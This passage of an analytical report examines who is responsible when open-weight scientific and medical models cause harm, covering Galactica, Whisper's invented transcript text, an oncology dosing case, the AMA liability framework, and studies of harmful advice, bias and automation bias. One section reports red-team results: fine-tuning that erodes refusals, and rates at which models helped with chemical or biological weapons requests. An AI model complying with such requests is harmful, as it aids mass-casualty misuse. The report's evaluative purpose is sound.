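Meta shut the Galactica demo but kept offering the weights. On 18 November 2022, a Hugging Face staff member likewise disabled the box for trying the largest model on that model's page but left the files available (page history, Hugging Face 2022). Gelman was puzzled that Meta could call the demo paused while the models remained available.

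A demo arguably calls for more care than a release of weights. Anyone with a browser could use Galactica's demo. The largest set of weights needs about 240 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter, far more than a home computer has, so the people who ran it were more likely to know what they were doing. A company that hosts a demo also chooses the settings, writes the text around it and can watch how people use it. Ng and Taylor both directed their criticism at the demo.

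But anyone who has the weights can put up a new demo. AI Weirdness missed Meta's demo and instead tested one hosted by Hugging Face, which used a much smaller version of Galactica. Meta could not close that demo or recall the files.

Publishing the weights also had benefits, because outsiders could keep examining the model after Meta closed the demo. *SciDFM* (2024) compared a newer science model with two sizes of Galactica, and a group at Ohio State University adapted a Galactica model for chemistry. LeCun makes a broader argument for open release in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, where he calls the concentration of power in proprietary AI systems a bigger danger than any other.

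Treating these as different duties seems more useful than ranking them. Whoever runs a demo should describe it honestly, watch how people use it and switch it off if it does harm. Whoever publishes weights can't monitor every use or switch the model off, and so should test and document it more thoroughly before release. Meta did both with Galactica, so it had both sets of duties. The university in the dosing case never ran a service, so the complaints about Galactica's settings and filters don't apply to it, but the complaint about missing checks does.

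### What releasers changed afterwards

In February 2023, Meta released its next major model, Llama, only to researchers who filled in a form. LeCun said this was because people had thrown "vitriol" at the company the last time it gave everyone access. Within about a week, someone had posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, according to VentureBeat. Pineau said that Meta had also learned to publish guides to responsible use.

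Warnings like those for AstroLLaMA and AstroSage are now common among specialist models. The OSU NLP Group warns in *LlaSMol-Galactica-6.7B* that its chemistry model may give incorrect information and tells people to use it at their own risk. Galactica may have had little to do with the spread of these warnings. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica and openly admitted that it invented facts, and soon millions of people had seen a chatbot do so.

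Testing for the intended use seems to have changed less, since AstroSage was tested with multiple-choice questions and accuracy scores for MedGemma 2's phone build are missing. Galactica is also still available. Its Hugging Face page, *GALACTICA 120 B*, showed 701 downloads of the largest version in one month in mid-2026. The page warns that training on good academic papers does not stop the model from making things up.

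## The view that responsibility is shared or falls on those who deploy the model

The university published the oncology model, but a company chose to use it to summarize patient records, which the university had neither suggested nor tested. A hospital chose to have doctors in busy clinics work from those summaries, and the doctor relied on them. Some people therefore hold that whoever turns a research model into a working tool is responsible for what the tool does. Others divide responsibility among everyone involved, according to which risks each party could best have known about and prevented.

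### The case for holding the deployer responsible

Whoever chooses a tool's purpose is well placed to know how much harm its errors could do. The company also had several hundred real records to test on, which privacy rules may have kept from the university. It charges for its product, so it can spend part of the price on testing and insurance. Holding deployers liable would ease the worry that academics will stop giving models away, because the cost would fall on the businesses that profit from the models.

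The hospital knew things the company did not, such as how its records showed dose changes and how much time its doctors had for each patient. If the hospital had downloaded the weights and built the tool itself, it would have had the company's duties as well as its own.

The deployer's responsibility is less clear when the releaser knew of a fault and did not disclose it. If the university had known that its model tends to keep old doses and had left this off the model card, few people would blame only the company. The case against the deployer is strongest when the releaser has disclosed the fault and advised against the use, as OpenAI did with Whisper.

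### Whisper in the clinic

Whisper is a speech-to-text model whose weights OpenAI published in September 2022 under a licence that permits almost any use. Much like a language model, it produces text word by word and can invent some of it, though it is not a scientific model. OpenAI warned in the model card that transcripts might include words nobody had spoken, and recommended against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" where inaccuracy could have serious consequences.

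The company Nabla built a tool on Whisper that writes up medical appointments. By October 2024 more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using it, according to an Associated Press investigation by Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann.

Schellmann had also worked on the best-known measurement of the fault, *Careless Whisper* (2024), with Koenecke, Choi and colleagues. In spring 2023 the team ran 13,140 short audio clips through OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper. The clips came from AphasiaBank, an archive of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The team transcribed each clip twice, some weeks apart, and examined those whose transcripts differed. This method misses invented text that is identical in both transcripts, so it probably undercounts.

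Whisper invented a phrase or a whole sentence in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for speakers without it. Koenecke and colleagues linked the difference to the longer silences in the speech of people with aphasia, which Whisper sometimes filled with text. They judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. In one clip, the speaker talked about a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

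Nabla told the Associated Press that it knew Whisper could invent text and was addressing the problem. It had trained its version further on medical speech, so the 1.4% figure may not apply to its notes, and the investigation named no patient injured by a false note. But Nabla erased the original recordings, citing data safety, so a doctor who doubted part of a note could check it only against memory. OpenAI had no part in that decision, and Nabla could have kept the recordings.

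That makes Nabla mainly responsible for errors in its notes, but OpenAI shares some of the responsibility. OpenAI's warning did not mention people with aphasia, and outside researchers found the difference using an existing archive. OpenAI had the resources to run the same test before release.

These figures are out of date. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips in December 2023, most no longer produced invented text. In March 2025 OpenAI launched newer transcription models, which it described as more reliable than Whisper, but it did not release their weights. Customers of a hosted service receive such improvements with little effort, but a firm that runs its own copy of an early Whisper has to notice the problem and replace the model. Only the deployer can do this job, too.

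### Who could have prevented the injury most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the shared view an economic basis in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so. With invented figures, and staff time at $150 an hour, the precautions in the dosing case might have cost this much:

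| Party | Precaution | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| University | Write and run 50 artificial records with a changed dose | $10,000, once |
| Company | Add changed doses to the tests it already runs | $3,000, once |
| Hospital | Compare 500 summaries with its own records, at 22 minutes each | $27,500, once |
| Doctors | Check the dose in 100,000 summaries a year, at 3 minutes each | $750,000 a year |

On these figures, the company should have caught the error. But if 20 companies built tools on the same model, together they would spend $60,000 to find a fault that the university could have found for $10,000. A fault that comes with the weights and affects everyone is therefore usually cheapest to find before release, while one that arises from a particular use is cheapest to find when someone sets up that use. If the model had failed only on the unusual layout of this hospital's records, it would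 have been up to the hospital to find the fault.

Calabresi's test is meant to prevent future accidents, and the party held responsible under it may not be the one to blame. A doctor who ignores an obvious warning is at fault even if a programmer could have removed the danger at lower cost. Doctors' checks also remain useful after everyone else has tested the model, because rare errors get through.

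### The American Medical Association's proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, issued a framework on 29 October 2026, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026), and presented it as a call for "clear accountability to protect patients". The framework gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the reasoning that physicians do not control much of the development and deployment of these tools, so nobody should expect them to be the safeguard against harm to patients.

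The framework also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). These are contractual promises to cover the other side's losses, and Google's terms for its health models include one. If the hospital in the dosing case had signed such a clause, the patient might win a claim against the company, but the hospital would pay. The company would then have little financial reason to add changed doses to its tests. A vendor can fairly ask for protection against a customer who alters the tool or uses it for something else, but a clause that also covers the vendor's own carelessness defeats the purpose of dividing responsibility.

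In November the AMA turned to legislation. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes its new policy:

- Federal and state laws should protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data.
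- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible when they require the use of a particular product and it causes a harmful error.

The AMA wants patients' claims to go to manufacturers and vendors, and possibly to health systems that required the tool, instead of becoming malpractice claims against the physician. In one of its examples, a system recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. The doctor in the dosing case was better able to check the inputs because the full record was available.

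Doctors keep some duties when they use AI. AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* tells physicians who use AI to write notes that they need to understand the tool and that it can put errors into the medical record. A speaker at an AMA panel went further and called physicians "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*. The speaker also wanted the law to make developers disclose what their tools can do. The two demands are compatible if doctors are responsible for what they could have known and developers for what they didn't tell doctors.

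The proposed protection depends heavily on the words "as intended". It might not cover the doctor, who did not follow the hospital's instruction to check every summary from the company's tool against the record. But checking them all would have taken longer than reading the record without the tool. The protection is worth little if a seller or hospital can remove it by writing an instruction that nobody has time to follow. A fairer test would be whether the doctor used the tool as its seller and the hospital actually expected.

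### What hospitals and manufacturers want

In its advice on the federal government's AI plan, the AMA supported limiting physicians' liability for AI errors and dividing liability appropriately. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the association, told TechNation that the party at fault is often the developer, the software vendor, the implementer or the buyer, and that putting all the liability on the end user "seems misguided". The AMA represents doctors, who would pay less if this argument succeeded, but that does not make the argument wrong.

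Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because flaws are hard to find in a "black box". AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the US Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. The agency oversees only software that counts as a medical device, which leaves out some of the AI that hospitals use.

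The hospitals' argument is weak for a tool that summarises records, because a hospital has both the summary and the original record and can compare them without looking inside the model. The argument is even weaker for open weights, because the releaser cannot monitor them. The company can help by collecting error reports from all its customers, but it learns of most errors only if the hospitals tell it.

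AdvaMed has a point about risk, since a tool that drafts appointment letters needs less monitoring than one that reports chemotherapy doses. The greater risk justifies monitoring the second tool closely, but it doesn't relieve the tool's maker of responsibility.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding that companies which design, train and deploy AI systems bear responsibility for what the systems do. He expects the responsible party to differ from case to case. Contracts can still protect a company. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

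### A division for open-weight models

The AMA's three groups don't include a university that gives weights away or a website that hosts them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is written specifically for open-weight models. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI published it in November. It covers the most capable general models, and mainly their misuse for purposes such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it applies to an oncology model only by analogy.

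This view's central observation is that a developer's controls "do not travel with the weights", so much of the power to prevent harm passes to other people. Tse and colleagues therefore want each party that adapts, hosts or deploys a model to set up its own procedures for managing risk, suited to what that party can do.

Tse and colleagues ask the original developer to act earlier, by choosing training data with later misuse in mind, testing both the model and what others could turn it into, and publishing detailed documentation with the weights. They also want it to consider releasing the model in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, when selected security partners examined the model first and the public got the weights only after the safety evaluations. Hosting platforms can check who downloads a model and give outsiders a place to inspect its documentation.

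Under this division, the university in the dosing case would have given the model to two or three hospitals for a trial before posting it publicly. One of them might have noticed the old doses while the university could still correct every copy. After publication, the hospital and the company would have to watch for errors and install corrections, because Tse and colleagues note that an update to an open-weight model helps only if downstream users choose to adopt it.

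Z.AI has an interest here too, since it publishes weights and benefits if others take on duties after release. But under the framework, developers also have substantial duties before release, and their internal procedures are the foundation. Tse and colleagues take no position on who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes, and call the question open.

### Gaps between the parties

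Dividing responsibility can leave some of it with nobody. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus found signs of this when they interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Engineers usually build AI systems from modules that others have written, which are designed so that people can use them without knowing how they work inside. When asked about questions in responsible AI guidelines, such as whom a system might harm, the interviewees often thought that the questions were not theirs to answer or that they had no power to act on them. Many thought the work belonged to the previous or next person in the chain.

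Interviews with 27 people can't establish how common this attitude is, and Widder and Nafus did not measure whether it led to worse products. The dosing case shows how it could. The university left clinical testing to others, and the company assumed that an oncology model could handle doses. The hospital relied on the company's tests, and the doctor relied on the hospital. Each acted sensibly, but nobody tested the model on a record with two doses.

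Sharing responsibility can let more errors through if each party relaxes because the others are also checking. Suppose one party is solely responsible and catches 80% of dangerous errors, so 20% get through. If three parties each checked as carefully and independently, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, would get through. But if each relied on the other two and caught only 40%, then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, would get through, slightly more than with one careful party. Real checks are also rarely independent, since all the parties may be trusting the same exam scores.

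Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School warned that the parties "may point to one another as the party at fault" and may already have shifted liability among themselves by contract, Medical Brief reports. Patients may also struggle to get information about how the product works, or to prove that it caused the bad outcome. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who wrote a report on the subject with Cohen and others, thought courts were well equipped to resolve such questions. However, an injured patient has to pay for the lawsuit while the court decides who is at fault.

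Defenders of the shared view can reply that duties may overlap. The company's duty to test doses need not shrink because the university had the same duty, just as a pilot must still do a check that a mechanic has already done. The law can also let the patient claim the full sum from any one of the liable parties, as European product law does, so that the patient doesn't have to divide the blame. That party can then recover the rest from the others.

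Widder and Nafus suggest a remedy that does not depend on courts. They borrow the idea of "located accountability" from Lucy Suchman, who studies how people work with technology. Nobody in a long chain can see all of it, so each person should start from what they can see from their own position and from their obligations to the people they deal with. Under this approach, the company would have asked the university what it had tested. With one email, the company would have learned that the university had never used a patient record and that the testing was up to the company.

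### Unequal means

A duty that one party can easily meet could ruin another. Google can test MedGemma on thousands of records, but the university group may consist of a professor and two students whose funding ends in spring. If the group had to meet a device maker's standards, it would probably not publish its model, and the company would have to pay for one or train its own. The deployer can also be the party with fewer resources. A two-person start-up might build a clinical tool on Google's weights and be far less able than Google to find faults in them.

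Tse and colleagues scale duties to how dangerous a model is, so models well below the frontier need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. This would lighten the duties of most academic releasers, but it suits misuse better than medical error, because an 8-billion-parameter model that is little help to a terrorist can still misreport a dose as dangerously as a large one. For a scientific model, the intended use is a better guide to how much testing it needs, and the integrator usually decides that use.

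Compulsory insurance would solve part of the problem on the integrator's side. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company sells its tool to 50 hospitals and that one injury costing $2 million can be expected every five years. Premiums would have to total at least $400,000 a year, or $8,000 per hospital, which customers could afford. An insurer would want to see test results before setting a price, so a start-up that had tested nothing would pay more or get no cover.

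The AMA's demand concerns AI companies, and extending it to every group that posts weights would again obstruct free release. If a university has tested the uses it invites and disclosed what it has not tested, and a company then sells the model for hospital use, the company is better able to prevent injuries and has the money to compensate people for them.

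## How often these models produce harmful, biased or unfaithful text

No single figure shows how often these models produce harmful, biased or unfaithful text. Researchers measure these problems in different ways, and each rate depends on the task, the strictness of the judges and the share of difficult cases. Most large studies also test general models, so their results are only a rough guide to a university's specialist model with 8 billion parameters.

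These rates still affect responsibility, because whoever releases a model can hardly call an error unforeseeable if it appeared in a quarter of outputs in published tests.

### Harmful medical advice

Researchers can measure harm without injuring anyone if doctors decide in advance which actions would help or hurt a patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started with 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, ten in each of ten specialties. For each case, they listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine test or prescribing a particular antibiotic, for a total of 4,249. Three doctors rated every action on a nine-point scale that weighs its benefit against its potential harm. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action, and an error of omission if it leaves out an action the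 patient needs.

The July 2026 version focuses on 28 recent models. The worst model made at least one error that could have caused severe harm in 22.6% of cases. The best models made about a third as many such errors as weaker ones. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. If a model makes a severe error in 20% of cases and follows this pattern, it omits something vital in about 16% of cases and recommends something dangerous in about 4%.

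These are potential harms, since no patient received the advice. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary doctor who does nothing but reassure every patient, and this did more potential harm than any model. The leading models also scored higher than general physicians working without AI. A hospital might therefore help its patients by adopting a model that still makes severe errors. The company in the dosing case cannot use that defence, because the alternative to its summary was the record itself, which contained the right dose.

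Open-weight models are not necessarily worse than hosted ones on this test. ICT&Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* lists results from the study's first version, in which the open-weight DeepSeek R1 scored 58.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5 58.3% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9%. The article calls these figures accuracy, but they are the harmonic mean of three scores:

overall score = 3 / (1/safety + 1/completeness + 1/restraint)

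The safety score falls as harmful errors become more numerous or more severe. Completeness is the share of cases in which the model recommended everything that was highly appropriate, and restraint is the share of its advice that was clearly appropriate rather than of doubtful value. The harmonic mean of the three stays close to the lowest score, so a model cannot make up for dangerous advice by being thorough.

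All three models are now old, and DeepSeek R1 is a very large general model, so its result is weak evidence about a model small enough for a university to train. Wu and colleagues give some reason to expect small models to do worse. When doctors reworded the cases slightly, every model's performance fell, and the weaker models lost proportionally more. A tool built on a weak model may pass its seller's tests and then do worse on notes written in a particular hospital's style.

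Exam scores, which releasers usually publish, only partly substitute for such a test. Wu and colleagues compared their results with six other benchmarks, including the MedQA exam on which Google reports MedGemma 2's progress. A typical benchmark accounted for about half of the variation in severe-error rates across all models (median R² 0.53), but only 9% among the better half of models. A good exam score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, though a very poor one is still a warning.

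### Bias by patient group

Bias is easier to isolate than harm because a researcher can change one detail about a patient and keep the medical facts the same. If the detail is clinically irrelevant and the advice changes, the model is biased, even if nobody knows which advice was best.

Omar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, some open and some proprietary, on 1,000 emergency cases. They presented each case in 32 versions that described the patient differently, for example as Black, homeless or rich, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The models directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often than the reference group. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for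 some LGBTQIA+ groups, and advanced imaging, such as CT or MRI, more often for patients with high incomes.

Omar and colleagues found no support for these differences in clinical reasoning or guidelines. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital because they have nowhere to recover, but income is no reason to scan one patient and not another with the same symptoms. All nine models showed these patterns, so a hospital could not have avoided them by choosing a hosted model over an open one.

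Biases vary from model to model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compares three Chinese models, Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie, on tasks such as diagnosis, treatment and writing cases for medical students. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave ethnic minorities out of its teaching cases. Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication. Releasers often use Qwen as a base model, so a group that fine-tunes a version of it on medical papers may pass on its bias about women's pain even if the group's own training data is unbiased.

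It is hard to say which model is the most biased overall because studies measure bias differently. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found studies that used accuracy, probability indices or how often each group appeared in the output, measures that cannot be converted into one another. Some results are also ambiguous. In one study from the review, the old model GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.5% of White patients and up to 62.3% of Black patients. The gap could be prejudice or a correct estimate of a real difference in survival, and only the patients' actual outcomes could show which. Omar and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by changing the demographic label on otherwise identical cases.

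### Bias by species

Bias outside medicine often comes from what scientists have chosen to study. For example, public databases contain far more protein sequences from some species than from others. A protein language model learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins and can then estimate how plausible a new sequence is. Biologists use that estimate to choose which proteins to make.

Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree of life*, found that these models systematically rate proteins from certain species as more plausible, regardless of the protein. They traced much of this bias to the unequal representation of species in sequence databases. The bias can undermine protein design. For example, if a biologist starts with an enzyme from a hot-spring microbe and accepts every change that raises the model's score, the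 enzyme may come to resemble those of better-studied species that live at ordinary temperatures and lose the heat tolerance that made it useful.

This does not harm patients directly, and the biologist will probably discover the loss in the laboratory after some weeks of wasted work. The releaser can best prevent it, because it can count the species in its training data and publish the count.

### Summaries that claim too much

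A summary can be unfaithful without containing an invented fact. If a trial found that a drug reduced pain in 60 adults under 50, the sentence "the drug reduces pain" overstates the finding by dropping the age limit and presenting a past result as a general truth.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. DeepSeek and Llama are open-weight, and AstroSage comes from the same model family as Llama 3.3.

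Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries by people, and report that the models' were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. This is an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70), and odds ratios overstate the difference in likelihood when an event is common. If people overgeneralised in 10% of their summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 35%, or three and a half times as often.

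The tested models date from early 2025 or before. Models released since then may do better, although the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones.

Many overgeneralisations are harmless, and scientists make them in their own abstracts. How much they matter depends on the reader. An astronomer who reads that a survey "shows" something will probably open the paper before building on it, but a doctor may prescribe a drug to a patient of 80 because the summary omitted the age limit. The rate of 26% to 73% therefore includes harmless errors as well as dangerous ones, but anyone who releases or sells a summarising tool should still expect this fault and test for it.

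### Truthfulness in scientific models

Few studies test several specialist models together on anything other than knowledge. *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025), a study done at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, compared four science models with three general ones on truthfulness, resistance to misleading changes in a question, safety and research ethics. The science models were Galactica, FORGE-L (Oak Ridge's own), SciGLM-6B and Darwin1.5-7B, which specialises in materials and chemistry.

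For the truthfulness test, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 500 questions and reference answers in each of four sciences, based on review articles. It also graded the models' answers from 0 to 1. Two other programs checked for hallucinations. SelfCheckNLI runs the same question through a model several times and flags answers that contradict one another. Lynx compares the model's answer with the reference answer. The table gives the results for chemistry and the success rate of requests for help with chemical or biological weapons or drugs.

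| Model | Type | GPT-4o's grade | Flagged by SelfCheckNLI | Flagged by Lynx | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | General, hosted | 0.95 | 7% | 39% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | General, hosted | 0.78 | 23% | 91% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | General, open-weight | 0.64 | 45% | 61% | 14% |
| FORGE-L | Science | 0.49 | 45% | 86% | 70% |
| SciGLM-6B | Science | 0.31 | 51% | 73% | 92% |
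| Darwin1.5-7B | Science | 0.31 | 50% | 73% | 14% |
| Galactica-120B | Science | 0.30 | 54% | 68% | 56% |

Claude is second best by SelfCheckNLI and worst by Lynx, probably because the two methods measure different things. SelfCheckNLI checks for consistency, so it doesn't flag a falsehood that a model repeats every time. Lynx may flag a true statement because the reference answer doesn't include it, which would penalise long and detailed answers. Neither percentage is the share of answers that are false. A releaser who put only the SelfCheckNLI result on a model card would make Claude look four times as reliable as one who published the Lynx result.

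GPT-4o's grades may also be biased, because GPT-4o wrote the reference answers it graded against and gave the best grades to another OpenAI model. Herron and colleagues had two groups of five scientists check the method, but each group rated only five question-and-answer pairs per stage. Still, the gap between 0.95 and about 0.3 is probably too wide for bias to explain.

Some of the low scores reflect trouble following instructions rather than a lack of knowledge. On SciQ, a set of school-level science questions with four options each, FORGE-L got 15% right, below the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 31% to 97% when the prompt included two worked examples, which could hardly have taught it school science. A user who asks a question without including examples may get the worse performance.

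The ethics test shows the same effect. Herron and colleagues described research situations involving matters such as animal testing and data privacy, and asked the models whether each was ethical. The general models answered at least 96% correctly in every category. Without examples, Galactica and FORGE-L scored between 42% and 55%, close to chance. Darwin scored 52% to 68% without examples and 79% to 96% with two. A yes-or-no test like this can show whether a model recognises a textbook violation, but not whether it would raise the problem unprompted while helping to plan an experiment.

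### Whether specialisation makes a model more accurate

Herron and colleagues concluded that researchers may currently do better with the general models. Their comparison can't show that specialisation made the science models worse, because those models were also older and mostly much smaller. A fair comparison would test each science model against the base model it came from.

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested seven medical language models against their base models on medical questions. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, so that a prompt written for one didn't disadvantage the other. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and lost 38.2%. The base models had apparently learned most of the medicine in these tests from their general training,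 and the extra medical training sometimes damaged other skills.

Astronomy gives a better result for specialisation, since AstroSage beat Meta's chat version of its base model on the olympiad problems.

The clearest gain comes from training for a narrow task. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models estimate the probability, p, that a biological hypothesis is true, given results from related experiments. A hypothesis might be that a certain drug makes a gene less active in a certain kind of cancer cell. The estimates were graded with the Brier score, the average of (p − θ)², where θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the hypothesis is true and 0.64 if it is false. Half of the hypotheses were true, and a model that always estimates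 50% scores 0.25.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both general models, did no better than this, within the margin of error. They could often tell which of two hypotheses was more likely, but they gave probabilities that were systematically too low. Igoe and colleagues then trained the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B on the task and called the result Ibis0. The best version of Ibis0 scored 0.177, while the original Qwen3 scored worse than 0.25. It also ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5.

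Ibis0 had an advantage because it was trained on thousands of examples in the same format and from the same three fields. To see how much it had learned about evidence in general, Igoe and colleagues trained a version on two of the fields and tested it on the third. It kept 70% of the full model's performance on drug experiments, but only 26% on studies linking genes to traits. Its probabilities in the new field were still roughly the right size, but it was much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

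This is relevant to the university's model in the dosing case. Training on cancer papers may well have improved its answers about cancer papers, but neither the university's exam scores nor the word "oncology" in a model's name shows whether the training also improved its reading of hospital records.

### Whether specialisation makes a model less safe

General chat models usually receive safety training, which teaches them to refuse dangerous requests. Further training can undo some of this even if the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The original model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of 330 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model did so for about 16%. The Alpaca examples trained the model to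 follow instructions, and few or none trained it to refuse.

A chemistry or medical group that fine-tunes a chat model could have the same accident. It would not show up in the group's accuracy tests, where scores might even improve. This result has been public since 2023, so anyone who fine-tunes and releases a chat model today has good reason to repeat the base model's safety tests after fine-tuning.

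However, some science models in the table above may have high rates because they had little safety training to begin with, not because fine-tuning removed it. Galactica was a base model, and Darwin comes from the first LLaMA, which was not a chat model. Fine-tuning may have weakened the safeguards of SciGLM, which complied with 92% of the chemical and biological requests, but Herron and colleagues did not test its base model.

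When the requests concerned hacking, the attacks succeeded less often with the specialist models (17% for Galactica and 6% for Darwin) than with Claude (41%) or Llama 4 Scout (53%). Herron and colleagues suggest that Galactica and Darwin may know too little about hacking to help. The samples are also small. Claude's 4% on chemical and biological requests corresponds to one success in 28.

These figures cover requests for something dangerous. They don't predict how often a model will mislead a doctor who asks an honest question, and a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

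### From one summary to a whole report

Small error rates add up when someone relies on many outputs. Suppose 2% of a model's summaries contain a serious error and a researcher builds a report on 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 contains a serious error is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

Independence means that an error in one summary doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. But the same model wrote all 20 summaries, and it tends to fail on the same kind of text. For example, it might make a serious error in 40% of records where the dose changed and none elsewhere. If 5% of a hospital's records contain a changed dose, the overall error rate is 0.40 × 0.05, or 2%. On a cancer ward where half of the records contain one, the rate is 20%, and the chance of at least one serious error in 20 summaries rises to about 99%. On a ward where doses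 never change, both figures are zero. The university could have published the 2% rate in good faith, and only the hospital would have known which ward would use the tool.

Errors can also do more damage when they share a cause. If one summary in 20 is wrong at random, the other 19 may outweigh it when the researcher draws a conclusion. But if the model overgeneralises, many of the 20 will be wrong in the same direction, and reading more of them will make the researcher more confident in a wrong conclusion.

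## Whether users can catch the errors

Holding users responsible for an error is fair only if they could have found it with reasonable time and effort. Researchers have tested whether doctors and members of the public catch errors, and have audited published papers to see what scientists miss.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to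 NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given the original advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss in those cases was probably closer to 28 points. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may have helped, but it did not prevent the loss.

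Experience gives users some protection against wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product was simulated and wrote no text, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

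Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a setup closer to what a clinic might install. They used Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Scout because a clinic can run it on its own machines and keep the same version. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the model's answers with passages from guidelines and textbooks, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

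However, when a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 31 of 48 decisions (65%). These physicians had worked out their own answer first, whereas the doctor in the dosing case read the summary without having formed a view of the dose.

Some evidence from real clinics points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments, and found that their notes were nearly indistinguishable from those of doctors who worked without it. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying wholesale, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a dangerous error, because the analysis compared notes and did not plant mistakes.

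### Members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

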